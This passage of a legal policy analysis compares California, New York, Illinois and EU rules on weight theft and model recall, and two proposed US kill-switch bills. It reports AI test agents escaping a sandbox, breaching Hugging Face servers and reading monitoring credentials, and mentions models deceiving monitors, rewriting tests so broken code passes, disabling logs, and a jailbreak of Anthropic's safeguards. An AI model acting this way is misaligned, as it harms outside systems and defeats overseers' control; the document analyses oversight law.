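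Two other parts of the definition could cover a stolen model even if no one was injured. One is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which includes damage of more than $1 billion from a single incident. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a thief used the stolen model to attack several banks and caused $2 billion of damage, but directed the attack closely, the developer could argue that it had nothing to report. The July draft of SB 53 would have included an attack in which the model only assisted.

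The other part covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. It requires no injury, so an incident in which a model tricked its developer's monitoring system and copied its own weights to an outside server would probably be reportable at once. Theft of the same weights by a person would not be.

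California might also learn of a theft from an employee. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General that the company's activities, which include storing a model, pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. To determine which employees are protected, the law uses a broader definition of incidents than the one that determines what the company must report. The broader definition includes weight thefts that cause only property damage.

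When a theft does become reportable, the deadlines differ:

- In California, the developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to tell the Office of Emergency Services.
- In New York, it has 72 hours to tell a new office in the Department of Financial Services, counted from when it determines that an incident has occurred or has facts supporting a reasonable belief that one has.
- In Illinois, it has 72 hours from forming a reasonable belief to tell both the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

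The civil penalties for failing to report apply only to large developers, so a smaller company has the duty without the fine.

New York could still broaden its rule without a new statute. The RAISE Act lets the new office consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. The office could try to use this power to require reports of thefts that have caused no injury. Developers would presumably object that the legislature had considered a broader definition and replaced it.

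### The EU's security duty and its Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning that their most advanced capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses this risk. The provider (roughly, the developer that puts the model on the market) must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. According to the European Commission's guidance, the rules cover any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based and whether or not it charges for the model.

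The Act does not define "adequate". The details are in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission released in July 2025. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its safety and security chapter. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. A company that does not sign must show that it complies in some other way. In a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the chapter's chairs said they had written the chapter for only about 5 to 15 providers.

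Signatories commit to protecting their models against unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft throughout the models' lifetimes. The protection must be good enough to keep the systemic risks from such breaches acceptable. The state laws set no such goal against which to judge protection.

The commitment ends when the model's parameters are "made publicly available for download or securely deleted". A company that withdraws a model from sale but keeps its parameters must therefore continue to protect them. The Code does not specify who must have made the parameters public, so the commitment would apparently end even if a thief posted them online for anyone to download. If the thief kept them private, the developer would still have to protect its remaining copies.

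A model is also exempt if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief would gain little by stealing a model when a better one is free. This makes sense for a model that is worse at everything, but a model might be weaker at most tasks and stronger at designing proteins, and the word "inferior" does not settle whether such a model is exempt. Each stronger open-weight release can also bring more hosted models within the exemption without any action by their developers. Exempt models remain subject to Article 55 itself, though "adequate" protection for them may be quite modest.

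### The Commission's power to withdraw a model

SB 1047 would have required developers to prepare a shutdown switch but left them to decide when to use it. The EU does not require a switch, but Article 93 of its AI Act allows the European Commission to request that a provider "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".

A Commission request under Article 93 must be "necessary and appropriate". To request measures that reduce a systemic risk, the Commission first needs an evaluation that raises a "serious and substantiated concern". Article 93 does not set that condition for withdrawal or recall, which is odd because those steps are more drastic. The Commission would probably want an evaluation anyway, since the provider could challenge the decision in court. Before the Commission makes a request, the EU's AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the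 provider. If the provider offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

Under Article 101, a provider that refuses a request from the Commission can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties took effect, on the schedule given in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). For models already on the market before August 2025, enforcement begins in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

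For a hosted model, withdrawal would mean ending access for users in the EU. Withdrawal alone would not stop the developer from selling the model elsewhere or running it internally, so it is narrower than the "full shutdown" in SB 1047.

### A stolen model that has not yet hurt anyone

Suppose a thief copies the weights of a frontier model in February 2027, and the developer discovers the theft the next morning. The company is a large developer under all three state laws and sells access to the model in those states and the EU. Nobody has been hurt, and there is no sign that the thief has run the copy.

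| Law | Who must be told now | When that changes | Must anything be switched off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Nobody | Within 15 days of discovering that the theft has led to death or injury | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Nobody | Within 72 hours of a reasonable belief that it has | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Nobody | Within 72 hours of a reasonable belief that it has | No |
| EU AI Act, if the company signed the Code | The AI Office, within 5 days | Already reportable | Not automatically |
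| EU AI Act, if it did not sign | Arguably nobody | Without undue delay after a "serious incident" | Not automatically |

The EU is the only one of the four jurisdictions where the company may have to report the theft straight away. Under the Code (Samwald et al.), the exfiltration of a model's weights is a serious cybersecurity breach, which a signatory must report to the AI Office within five days of learning of it. For a company that has not signed, the reporting duty comes only from Article 55, which covers "serious incidents". The Act defines these by their results, such as a death, serious damage to property or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The company could argue that a theft with no such result is not a serious incident. The Commission could answer that a company outside the Code must still manage systemic risk properly, and that concealing a theft falls short of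 that duty.

A Californian company that has signed the Code may therefore have to report the theft to EU officials within a week, but it need not report it to California state officials. It can still tell them voluntarily, and a sensible company would also call the FBI. All three state laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so the company could not keep telling customers that nobody had ever taken its weights.

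None of the four laws requires the company to switch off its own service because of the theft. This is reasonable, since stopping the company's servers would not affect the thief's copy and would deprive lawful users of the model. The company might still want to pause its servers if the thief could have altered the weights or still had access to the machines. Its state framework might require this if the company had included such a step. Under the Code, a signatory that can no longer show that a model's systemic risks are acceptable has to act, if necessary by restricting or withdrawing the model. The Commission could request the same under Article 93.

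### What recall can mean for a downloaded file

Article 93 applies the terms "withdraw" and "recall" to models, but the Act defines them only for AI systems, the finished products built around models. Withdrawing a system means preventing its further supply. Recalling it means taking any measure "aiming to achieve" its return to the provider, its removal from service, or the disabling of its use.

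Withdrawal is fairly simple to apply to published weights. Springlex's annotated copy of the article, *Article 93 Power to request measures*, cites the Act's definition of making a model available on the market, which includes free supply in the course of a commercial activity. The Commission can therefore ask a company to stop offering its weights for download, even if the company never charged for them. This would slow the spread of new copies from the company's own page but would not affect existing copies.

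Recall is much harder. Returning a file achieves nothing if the holder keeps a copy, and ordinary published weights contain no technical control that would let the developer disable them remotely. The remaining option is removal from service, which each holder has to carry out. A carmaker can recall a car with faulty brakes because registration records show who owns it, and the owner usually wants the brakes fixed. An AI developer, however, may have no list of the people who downloaded its model, and some of them may want the model because of the fault.

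The developer could still publish a warning, ask hosting sites to remove the file, write to the business users it knows of, and offer them a safer version. Since the definition covers measures "aiming to achieve" a recall, a company that made a serious effort to do these things could probably comply even if thousands of copies survived. National authorities in the EU could go further with businesses they can identify, because they have separate powers to order dangerous AI systems out of service. A hospital that had built a diagnostic tool on the model would have to obey such an order even if the developer could not reach its copy.

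## The AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Two days after OpenAI disclosed that the models were its own, members of the US House of Representatives introduced two bills that would let the federal government order a company to shut down a model. H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act, would also require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their models. H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, is much longer and covers frontier developers in general, with one section on emergency orders. Neither bill has passed.

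### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems. To find the upper limit of their abilities, it had made them less likely to refuse such work and turned off the filters it uses on its public products, according to OpenAI (2026). The models were not supposed to have direct internet access, but they found a way to get it, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public that month, but an internal prototype was mainly responsible.

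The attack lasted from July 9 to July 13, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). The models took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. Even so, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026), which cites OpenAI's later technical report.

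Hugging Face ended the attack itself. Its staff detected the intruder, removed it from the affected machines, rebuilt them and replaced the stolen credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, states that the company did not yet know which model was responsible.

OpenAI says its security team also discovered the unusual activity. But Forlini cites a Reuters report that OpenAI employees began to see signs of the escape only over the weekend of July 18 and 19. If those dates are right, OpenAI noticed at least nine days after the attack began and five days after it ended.

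OpenAI had received warnings well before that. An internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission about a month before a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on June 27. Staff traced that activity to the agents, but the staff on call decided that they did not need to stop the evaluation. OpenAI has since accepted that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

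Sabin reported that on July 19, after the attack on Hugging Face was over, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test machine and eventually gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud systems. During these internal breaches, they were able to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

OpenAI then deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and barred its researchers from using it. These steps stopped inference but kept the weights.

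OpenAI seems to have been able to shut the models down throughout, since they ran on machines it controlled and its staff considered stopping the evaluation two weeks before the attack. The staff failed to recognise how serious the problem was, and a duty to maintain a kill switch would not by itself have corrected that. Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models had also broken into real systems during testing.

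### Whom H.R. 9917 covers

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23. The bill would have the Department of Homeland Security write the detailed rules through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The first rules would be due 90 days after the bill became law, which is very fast for a federal agency.

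A company would have to comply if it met all three of these conditions:

- it operates a "covered technology", or a system that incorporates one;
- it makes that technology available to others through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism";
- it and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

None of these conditions requires the company to have trained the model, so a cloud company that sells access to somebody else's model could have its own shutdown duty if it earned enough from the model. This improves on SB 1047, which left unclear whether a developer controlled a copy that its cloud partner ran. But the revenue condition will be hard to apply to a company that adds a model to an existing product. For example, the bill gives no method for working out how much of the price of an office software subscription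 comes from the AI assistant included in it.

A covered technology is an AI system developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at current US cloud prices. SB 1047 measured the cost at prices when training began, whereas H.R. 9917 does not fix a date. This could matter a lot. Suppose that 10²⁶ operations cost $110 million this year and cloud prices then fall by half:

$110 million × ½ = $55 million

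A model trained with that much computing power would be covered this year but exempt after the price fell, although it would be no less dangerous. The Department could prevent this, because the bill requires it to update both definitions every year. Companies that offer a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt.

### Four capabilities and a set of milder measures

Under the Department's rules, a covered company would have to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

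1. stop inference;
2. end user access;
3. suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose certain risks;
4. "shut down" the technology.

The bill does not define "shut down". Its list already includes stopping inference and ending access, so a court would probably look for some further meaning, such as halting training or cutting power to the machines. But the bill never mentions training, so a company could reasonably argue that "shut down" only means stopping inference and ending access together.

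For the third item, either the company or the Department can identify the account or pattern of use. The relevant risks include a breach of the company's own terms of service, which seems strange for a security agency to look for.

The bill does not require companies to rehearse a shutdown. The Department may investigate a company at any time, but it only has to check compliance after the company reports that it has obeyed an emergency order. An untested switch may fail in an emergency, and regular drills would add little burden.

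The Department would also have to consider requiring a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", meaning milder measures to use when there is credible evidence that an incident may happen. These include slowing the model down, limiting access or computing power, disabling one of the model's capabilities, suspending it, and moving the operations that depend on it to a backup system or an earlier version.

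The phrase and much of the list closely resemble *Deployment Corrections*, a 2023 paper by O'Brien and colleagues. They borrowed their approach from cybersecurity teams, who plan their response to a break-in before it happens. They grouped a developer's options into restrictions on who may use a model, how often, with which capabilities and for what purposes, with shutdown as the most severe option. The developer would prepare these tools, monitor the model, apply a correction when needed, then repair the model and review what happened. They also wanted developers to write the corrections into customer contracts, so that a sudden restriction would not be a breach.

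Suppose a company finds that its hosted coding agent sometimes turns off the logs that record its actions. The company could first remove the agent's ability to run commands but still let it suggest code. If that was not enough, it could return customers to last month's version. If the older version had the same fault, the company could stop the agent altogether.

The bill weakens this approach by requiring the Department only to "consider" it, so the Department could write a rule that requires the four capabilities and nothing else. The Department would also have to publish voluntary standards for shutting down a model, but these would be due within 180 days, about three months after the mandatory rules. It would make more sense to work out how to shut down a model properly before requiring companies to be ready to do it.

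### Incidents and emergency orders

The government's power to issue an order depends on a "covered incident". The bill lists four kinds, all of which must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws):

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the technology down;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage;
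- a model hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The last kind is extremely broad because it requires no harm. If a company tells a coding agent to fix a program and the agent instead rewrites the tests so that the broken program passes, the agent has arguably pursued an unintended goal. Companies see behaviour like this quite often. Read literally, the bill would require a report to the Department within 15 days of each case, and the Department would soon have far more reports than it could read.

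In other ways the list is rather narrow. Loss-of-control scenarios include a model gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, but nothing on the list covers a person stealing them. Misuse by a person counts only once it has caused ten deaths or $100 million of damage. If the police found a terrorist who had used a model to design a weapon but had not yet attacked anyone, the Secretary of Homeland Security could not issue an order on that basis.

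Once an incident has occurred, the Secretary may order the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident", but must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. This may include any of the four capabilities. The company must preserve the model's weights and its telemetry (the automatic records of what the model did), notify users and operators as far as practicable, and confirm that it has carried out the order. The Department must then verify this through an audit, inspection or other forensic review, and report to Congress.

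Preserving the weights for investigators also means a dangerous file still exists, and the bill does not require the company to protect it. Encrypting the file, as OpenAI did with its prototype, is a sensible way to keep it safe, and the Department could include encryption in the rules.

A company that disagrees with an order has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and a request not answered by then counts as refused. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The order remains in force while the Secretary reconsiders it, and the bill does not suspend it during the court case.

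The maximum penalty is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The larger figure would terrify a company that had only just met the revenue condition, but:

$20 million × 365 days = $7.3 billion

If a company earned more than $7.3 billion a year from a model, a full shutdown would cost it more revenue each day than the maximum penalty for ignoring the order. Few companies would openly defy the government just to save that difference. For those that might, the Attorney General's power to seek a court order is probably the more useful threat, because a court can punish contempt.

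### How the FRONTIER Act's orders differ

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give the Secretary of Commerce a similar power. It applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever their revenue. It does not expressly require developers to maintain a switch, though a developer without one could hardly obey an order in time.

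| | H.R. 9917 | H.R. 9925 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A covered incident has occurred | An imminent catastrophic risk, even if no incident has occurred |
| Duration | No limit | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days |
| Training | Not mentioned | Included |
| Internal use | Probably included if the company also sells access to a model | Included |
| Modified versions | Not mentioned | Included unless the order excludes them |
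| Maximum civil penalty | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day |

The most important difference is the trigger. H.R. 9925 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must be giving help with certain weapons that is not publicly available, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. This threshold is far higher than the one in H.R. 9917, but the Secretary can act before anyone is hurt. Only H.R. 9925 could allow an order in the example of the terrorist, while only H.R. 9917 could allow one for a model that caused $200 million of damage and then stopped.

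The Secretary begins with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. Before issuing it, the Secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close for that. The developer then has 10 days to request a hearing, which the Secretary must hold and decide within 30 days of the request. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order, with a full written finding, before the provisional one lapses. Each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time. The Secretary must lift an order once the danger has passed, and must answer within 14 days if a developer applies to have it lifted.

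H.R. 9925 clearly covers "development" and "internal use", so the Secretary could stop a training run or the use of a model that had never left the company. H.R. 9917 is less clear. Its list of possible actions is not exhaustive, so the Secretary of Homeland Security could argue that halting training is sometimes a proportionate response, but that would be a bold reading because the bill never mentions training. H.R. 9917 would not cover a startup that trains a powerful model without selling access to anything, however dangerous its experiments.

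H.R. 9925 also handles derivatives much better. An order automatically covers any model made by modifying the original's weights, including by fine-tuning, quantisation or merging. The bill sets no minimum cost for these modifications, so it avoids SB 1047's gap for cheap fine-tuning. An order also covers any model developed after it takes effect and trained in substantial part on the original's outputs, so a company could not escape the order by distilling the banned model into a new one.

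However, the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows about the order and acts "in concert or participation" with them. A cloud partner that kept serving the model after learning of the order would violate it. The order may in principle apply to a copy that a stranger had downloaded months earlier and was running at home, but it probably would not bind the stranger, who is not acting together with the developer.

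The two bills would conflict if Congress passed both as they stand. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would make its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Homeland Security could still act on smaller incidents, but an order based substantially on an imminent catastrophic risk would be unenforceable. Congress could resolve the conflict by adding a reference to the FRONTIER Act's procedure to the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917).

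H.R. 9925 would also cover thefts that state laws miss, because it would require developers to report unauthorised access to a model's weights even if no one has been hurt. As introduced, though, it would stop states from imposing their own incident-reporting duties on AI developers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the intended targets.

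### H.R. 9917 and the Hugging Face breach

The bill probably does not address the problems behind the breach, although its sponsors say it does in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a structured test, which the bill's definition of a covered incident excludes, and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

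On the testing point, the government could reasonably answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment", and that the environment was no longer controlled once the models had left it. Nobody at Hugging Face had agreed to take part in a test. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI says the breach occurred "during an internal evaluation". A company facing a shutdown order would argue in court that such a breach fell under that term.

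The point about release seems weaker. The bill defines a covered technology by its training cost, not by whether the public can use it, and OpenAI would be a covered company because of the models it does sell. Whether the breach was a loss-of-control scenario is also uncertain. OpenAI's evidence suggests that the models were pursuing the goal it had given them, solving the test, by means it had not intended. But the bill's examples include a model that gets around its monitoring or changes its restrictions without permission, which may be enough for the breach to qualify.

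The drafters are very unlikely to have had this breach in mind, because the copy on Lieu's website is stamped July 13, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI admitted its part. An exclusion for testing would have looked harmless then, since it spares companies from reporting every experiment in which a model misbehaves in a sealed environment. Congress could keep that benefit by adding that the exclusion ends when a model affects systems outside the test.

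Even with that change, the bill might not have stopped the attack. If OpenAI had treated the June 27 alert as a covered incident, its deadline to report it would have been July 12, three days after the attack began. Without such a report, the Department would not have known whom to give orders to, because even Hugging Face could not identify the model on July 16. The law might have helped indirectly by making staff more nervous about letting the evaluation continue.

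H.R. 9925 fits the breach somewhat better. It covers internal use and requires developers to report a loss of control, with no exception for testing. It also requires the largest developers to hire independent verification organisations, which must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if they conclude that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. An outside expert might have taken the June alert more seriously than the staff on call did. But the Secretary would still have needed evidence that the models could soon cause $1 billion of damage or hurt more than 50 people, which would have been hard to show before July 9.

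### Published weights and copies run by customers

H.R. 9917 would generally not cover a company that only publishes weights, because a downloadable file is not much like a hosted service or a programmatic interface, and a company that gives its model away is unlikely to earn $500 million from it. A company that also sells access to its published model, as Moonshot AI does with Kimi, could be covered if it earned enough. It would then need to be able to stop its own instances.

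The Department could change this when it updates the definitions, which requires it to consider "the manner in which the model weights of such technology are made available". It might decide that published weights are especially dangerous and extend the definitions to cover their publishers, or it might just as well conclude that a shutdown duty is pointless for such models and exempt them more clearly.

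Extending H.R. 9917 to publishers of models would revive the argument over the first draft of SB 1047. The bill requires a company to be able to stop inference of a covered technology "of such covered entity", but it lacks the words "controlled by a developer" that California eventually added. If the Department applied that duty to every downloaded copy, no publisher could comply, so the rule would effectively ban publishing large models. Congress should probably decide that question itself instead of leaving it to an annual update of definitions.

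Suppose a developer licenses a model to a bank, which runs it on its own servers for its staff. The bank does not offer the model to anyone else or earn $500 million from it, so it has no duties under the bill. The bill covers the developer because of its other business, but the developer has no access to the bank's servers.

It is unclear whether the bank's copy is a technology "of" the developer. If "of" refers to ownership, the developer must be able to stop a copy that it does not run. If it refers to operation, nobody is required to be able to stop that copy. The second reading is fairer to the developer and has some support elsewhere in the bill. After an emergency order, a company must notify each "operator or user" of the model as far as practicable, which suggests that the drafters expected some operators to be separate from the company. The bank would then receive a notice and could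 decide whether to turn the model off.

As under SB 1047, a cautious developer could add a way to stop such copies remotely or refuse to license its weights. Either would make the model less useful to customers who want their own copy so that nobody else can turn it off.

### Arguments over mandated shutdown

Supporters of H.R. 9917 argue that no law currently guarantees that a company can shut down its own model. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI made this point in the announcement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, which also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters favoured such a requirement. The poll shows support for an off switch but does not show whom voters would trust to use it.

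The duty adds little when a company runs one model on one group of its own machines, because it can already turn them off. The duty may add more for a large company with several versions running in many data centres, some of them owned by partners, and agents that can start further programs by themselves. Finding every instance could take such a company far longer than stopping one.

Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compared the bill to brakes, which allow cars to go fast. Businesses may be more willing to use AI agents that someone can reliably stop. The comparison works well for the capabilities a company must maintain but less well for emergency orders, because drivers control their own brakes.

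Andreessen Horowitz warned in 2024 that hackers could exploit a kill switch. The events of July strengthen this objection, because a model might attack the switch too. OpenAI's agents obtained administrator-level access and credentials for a monitoring tool, and an agent with similar access might be able to disable the controls that would stop it. This is a reason to give the switch separate credentials and keep it on systems the model cannot reach. Leaving it out would not make the agent safer. Neither bill gives the government its own switch, which would be a much more attractive target. The shutdown order goes to the company, whose engineers carry it out. H.R. 9917 should still require companies to secure the switch, which it currently does not do.

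**The government could abuse these powers.** An administration in a dispute with an AI company could call a trivial malfunction a loss of control and shut down the company's main product. The broad definition in H.R. 9917 makes this easier, and the Secretary who issued the order would also decide whether to reconsider it. Proportionality, the report to Congress and court review are real safeguards, but a company could lose many customers before a court ruled. H.R. 9925 requires more from the government, including public final orders and a hearing at which the Secretary must justify the restriction. But it bars courts from reviewing a provisional order before a final one exists, except on constitutional grounds, so a developer could be shut down for 45 days without a judge considering the evidence.

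Lieu and Moran can reply that the government already restricts models without a suitable procedure. Their announcement describes the June 2026 order against Anthropic as an awkward use of export law. If officials will act in an emergency anyway, a statute that specifies who may act and how to appeal could protect companies better than no statute. Frazier had complained that shutdown proposals leave these points unclear. Both bills name the responsible official and describe an appeal, but "loss of control" in H.R. 9917 is vague, so the complaint about when a shutdown is justified still stands.

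A shutdown would hurt innocent people who rely on services that depend on the model, possibly including people responding to the emergency. Hugging Face faced a smaller version of this problem in July, when it tried to analyse the attack with hosted models from Anthropic. The models' safeguards blocked much of the work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines, and advised other companies to have such a model ready before they need it.

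Both bills partly address this concern. H.R. 9917 requires the Department to consider backup systems and the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules. H.R. 9925 lets the Secretary restrict a model only for particular people, purposes or channels, so an order could leave hospitals and power companies with access. But as more businesses follow Hugging Face's advice, there will be more copies that an order to a developer cannot stop.

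**H.R. 9917 does not limit how long an order lasts** or say when the Secretary must lift it. If a company fixes the fault after four months, the 48-hour deadline for reconsideration and the 60-day deadline for going to court will have passed, and the bill provides no other way to ask for permission to restart the model. The Secretary could lift the order voluntarily, and the company might find a remedy in general administrative law, but it should not have to rely on either. This is the bill's clearest defect and one of the easiest to fix, since Congress could copy the expiry and rescission rules from H.R. 9925.

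### Where the bills stand

By late November 2026, H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. If it doesn't pass by then, a member will have to reintroduce it. Its chances may then be better, because Democrats will control the House and House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-highest leadership post on November 18.

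H.R. 9925 has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee the day it was introduced. Two of the sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, have struggled most with its effect on state laws. On November 19, Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would override only weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in place. Its text had not appeared as of late November. Lieu has said he would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling, and he is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

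Other AI bills have made little progress in this Congress. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was preparing his own kill-switch bill that week, but *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators did not expect any of the AI bills before them to advance.

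## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

About six weeks before members of the House introduced those two bills, the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The models ran on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners operated, so the company was able to switch them off within five hours of receiving the order. The order concerned foreign users, but Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut out everyone. Nobody could use Fable 5 for 19 days.

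### From launch to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners, who used it to find and repair flaws in important systems.

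Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic that also hosts its models, soon found a "jailbreak", a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on June 11. At 1pm the next day officials phoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, a source at the company told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026), but Anthropic did not comply.

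A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed at 5:21pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Users had lost access by about 10pm. Turning the models off probably took little time, since Anthropic's executives were still arguing with officials after learning that the order was coming. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the company's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available.

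The suspension was a shutdown only in the mildest sense, in that it ended user access. The letter did not require Anthropic to delete the weights or halt training, and it still allowed the company's American staff to use the models. Some instances presumably kept running, since Anthropic and government testers spent the following weeks examining the safeguards.

On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos 5. The list of approved organisations included more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", and the restrictions on Fable 5 did not change, Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

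The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on July 1. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised only to restore their access "as quickly as possible". Some Mythos 5 partners, including foreign ones, were also still waiting, because Anthropic had agreed to coordinate with the government on restoring their access even though it no longer needed a licence.

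### Why an order about foreigners shut out everyone

Lutnick's first letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Export rules define a foreign person, roughly, as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, and they also include foreign companies.

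To obey the order and still serve Americans, Anthropic would have had to know each user's location and immigration status. It could have guessed location from the user's internet address, though people can easily disguise that. Immigration status is much harder to determine, because an email address and a bank card do not show whether somebody in Chicago is a citizen, a green-card holder or a visiting student. When another company builds an app on Anthropic's API, Anthropic may know nothing about the app's users. Guessing would have been reckless because Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties.

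Selective access control is less disruptive for users than a full shutdown, but it is harder for the developer to carry out. A developer that controls the servers can stop a model for everyone, but to stop it for only some people it also needs reliable information about who they are, which it cannot collect in an evening. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now need controls based on users' nationality. Such controls would mean asking a very large number of people for identity documents, which many would refuse to provide and which would be a target for theft.

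The June 26 letter was far easier to comply with because it named organisations. Anthropic knows which organisation holds each account, so it could reopen the accounts of those named, and the exemption for foreign employees meant that nobody had to check nationalities. A government that wants a developer to restrict only some users would do better to choose a category that the developer already records.

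Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the government based the restriction on nationality because it had no better legal tool. Officials had first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models from everyone, including Americans, but no law gave them an obvious power to order that. Emergency economic powers require a threat that comes at least substantially from abroad. The Defense Production Act is mainly for making companies produce things, and no agency can recall AI software as the FDA can recall a drug. Export law was available immediately, but it controls only what foreigners receive.

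If Christakis is right, the government wanted a complete withdrawal that it probably could not order, and got it because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. Nationality is also a poor guide to who is dangerous. With a perfect nationality check, Anthropic could have kept serving Americans, including any criminals who knew the jailbreak, while a French hospital's security team would have lost access.

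### The dispute over the jailbreak

David Sacks, a White House adviser, argued for the government that a trusted partner of both sides had found a serious jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Officials described the export controls as a last resort after hours of calls, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). Rozenshtein reported that Sacks described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon".

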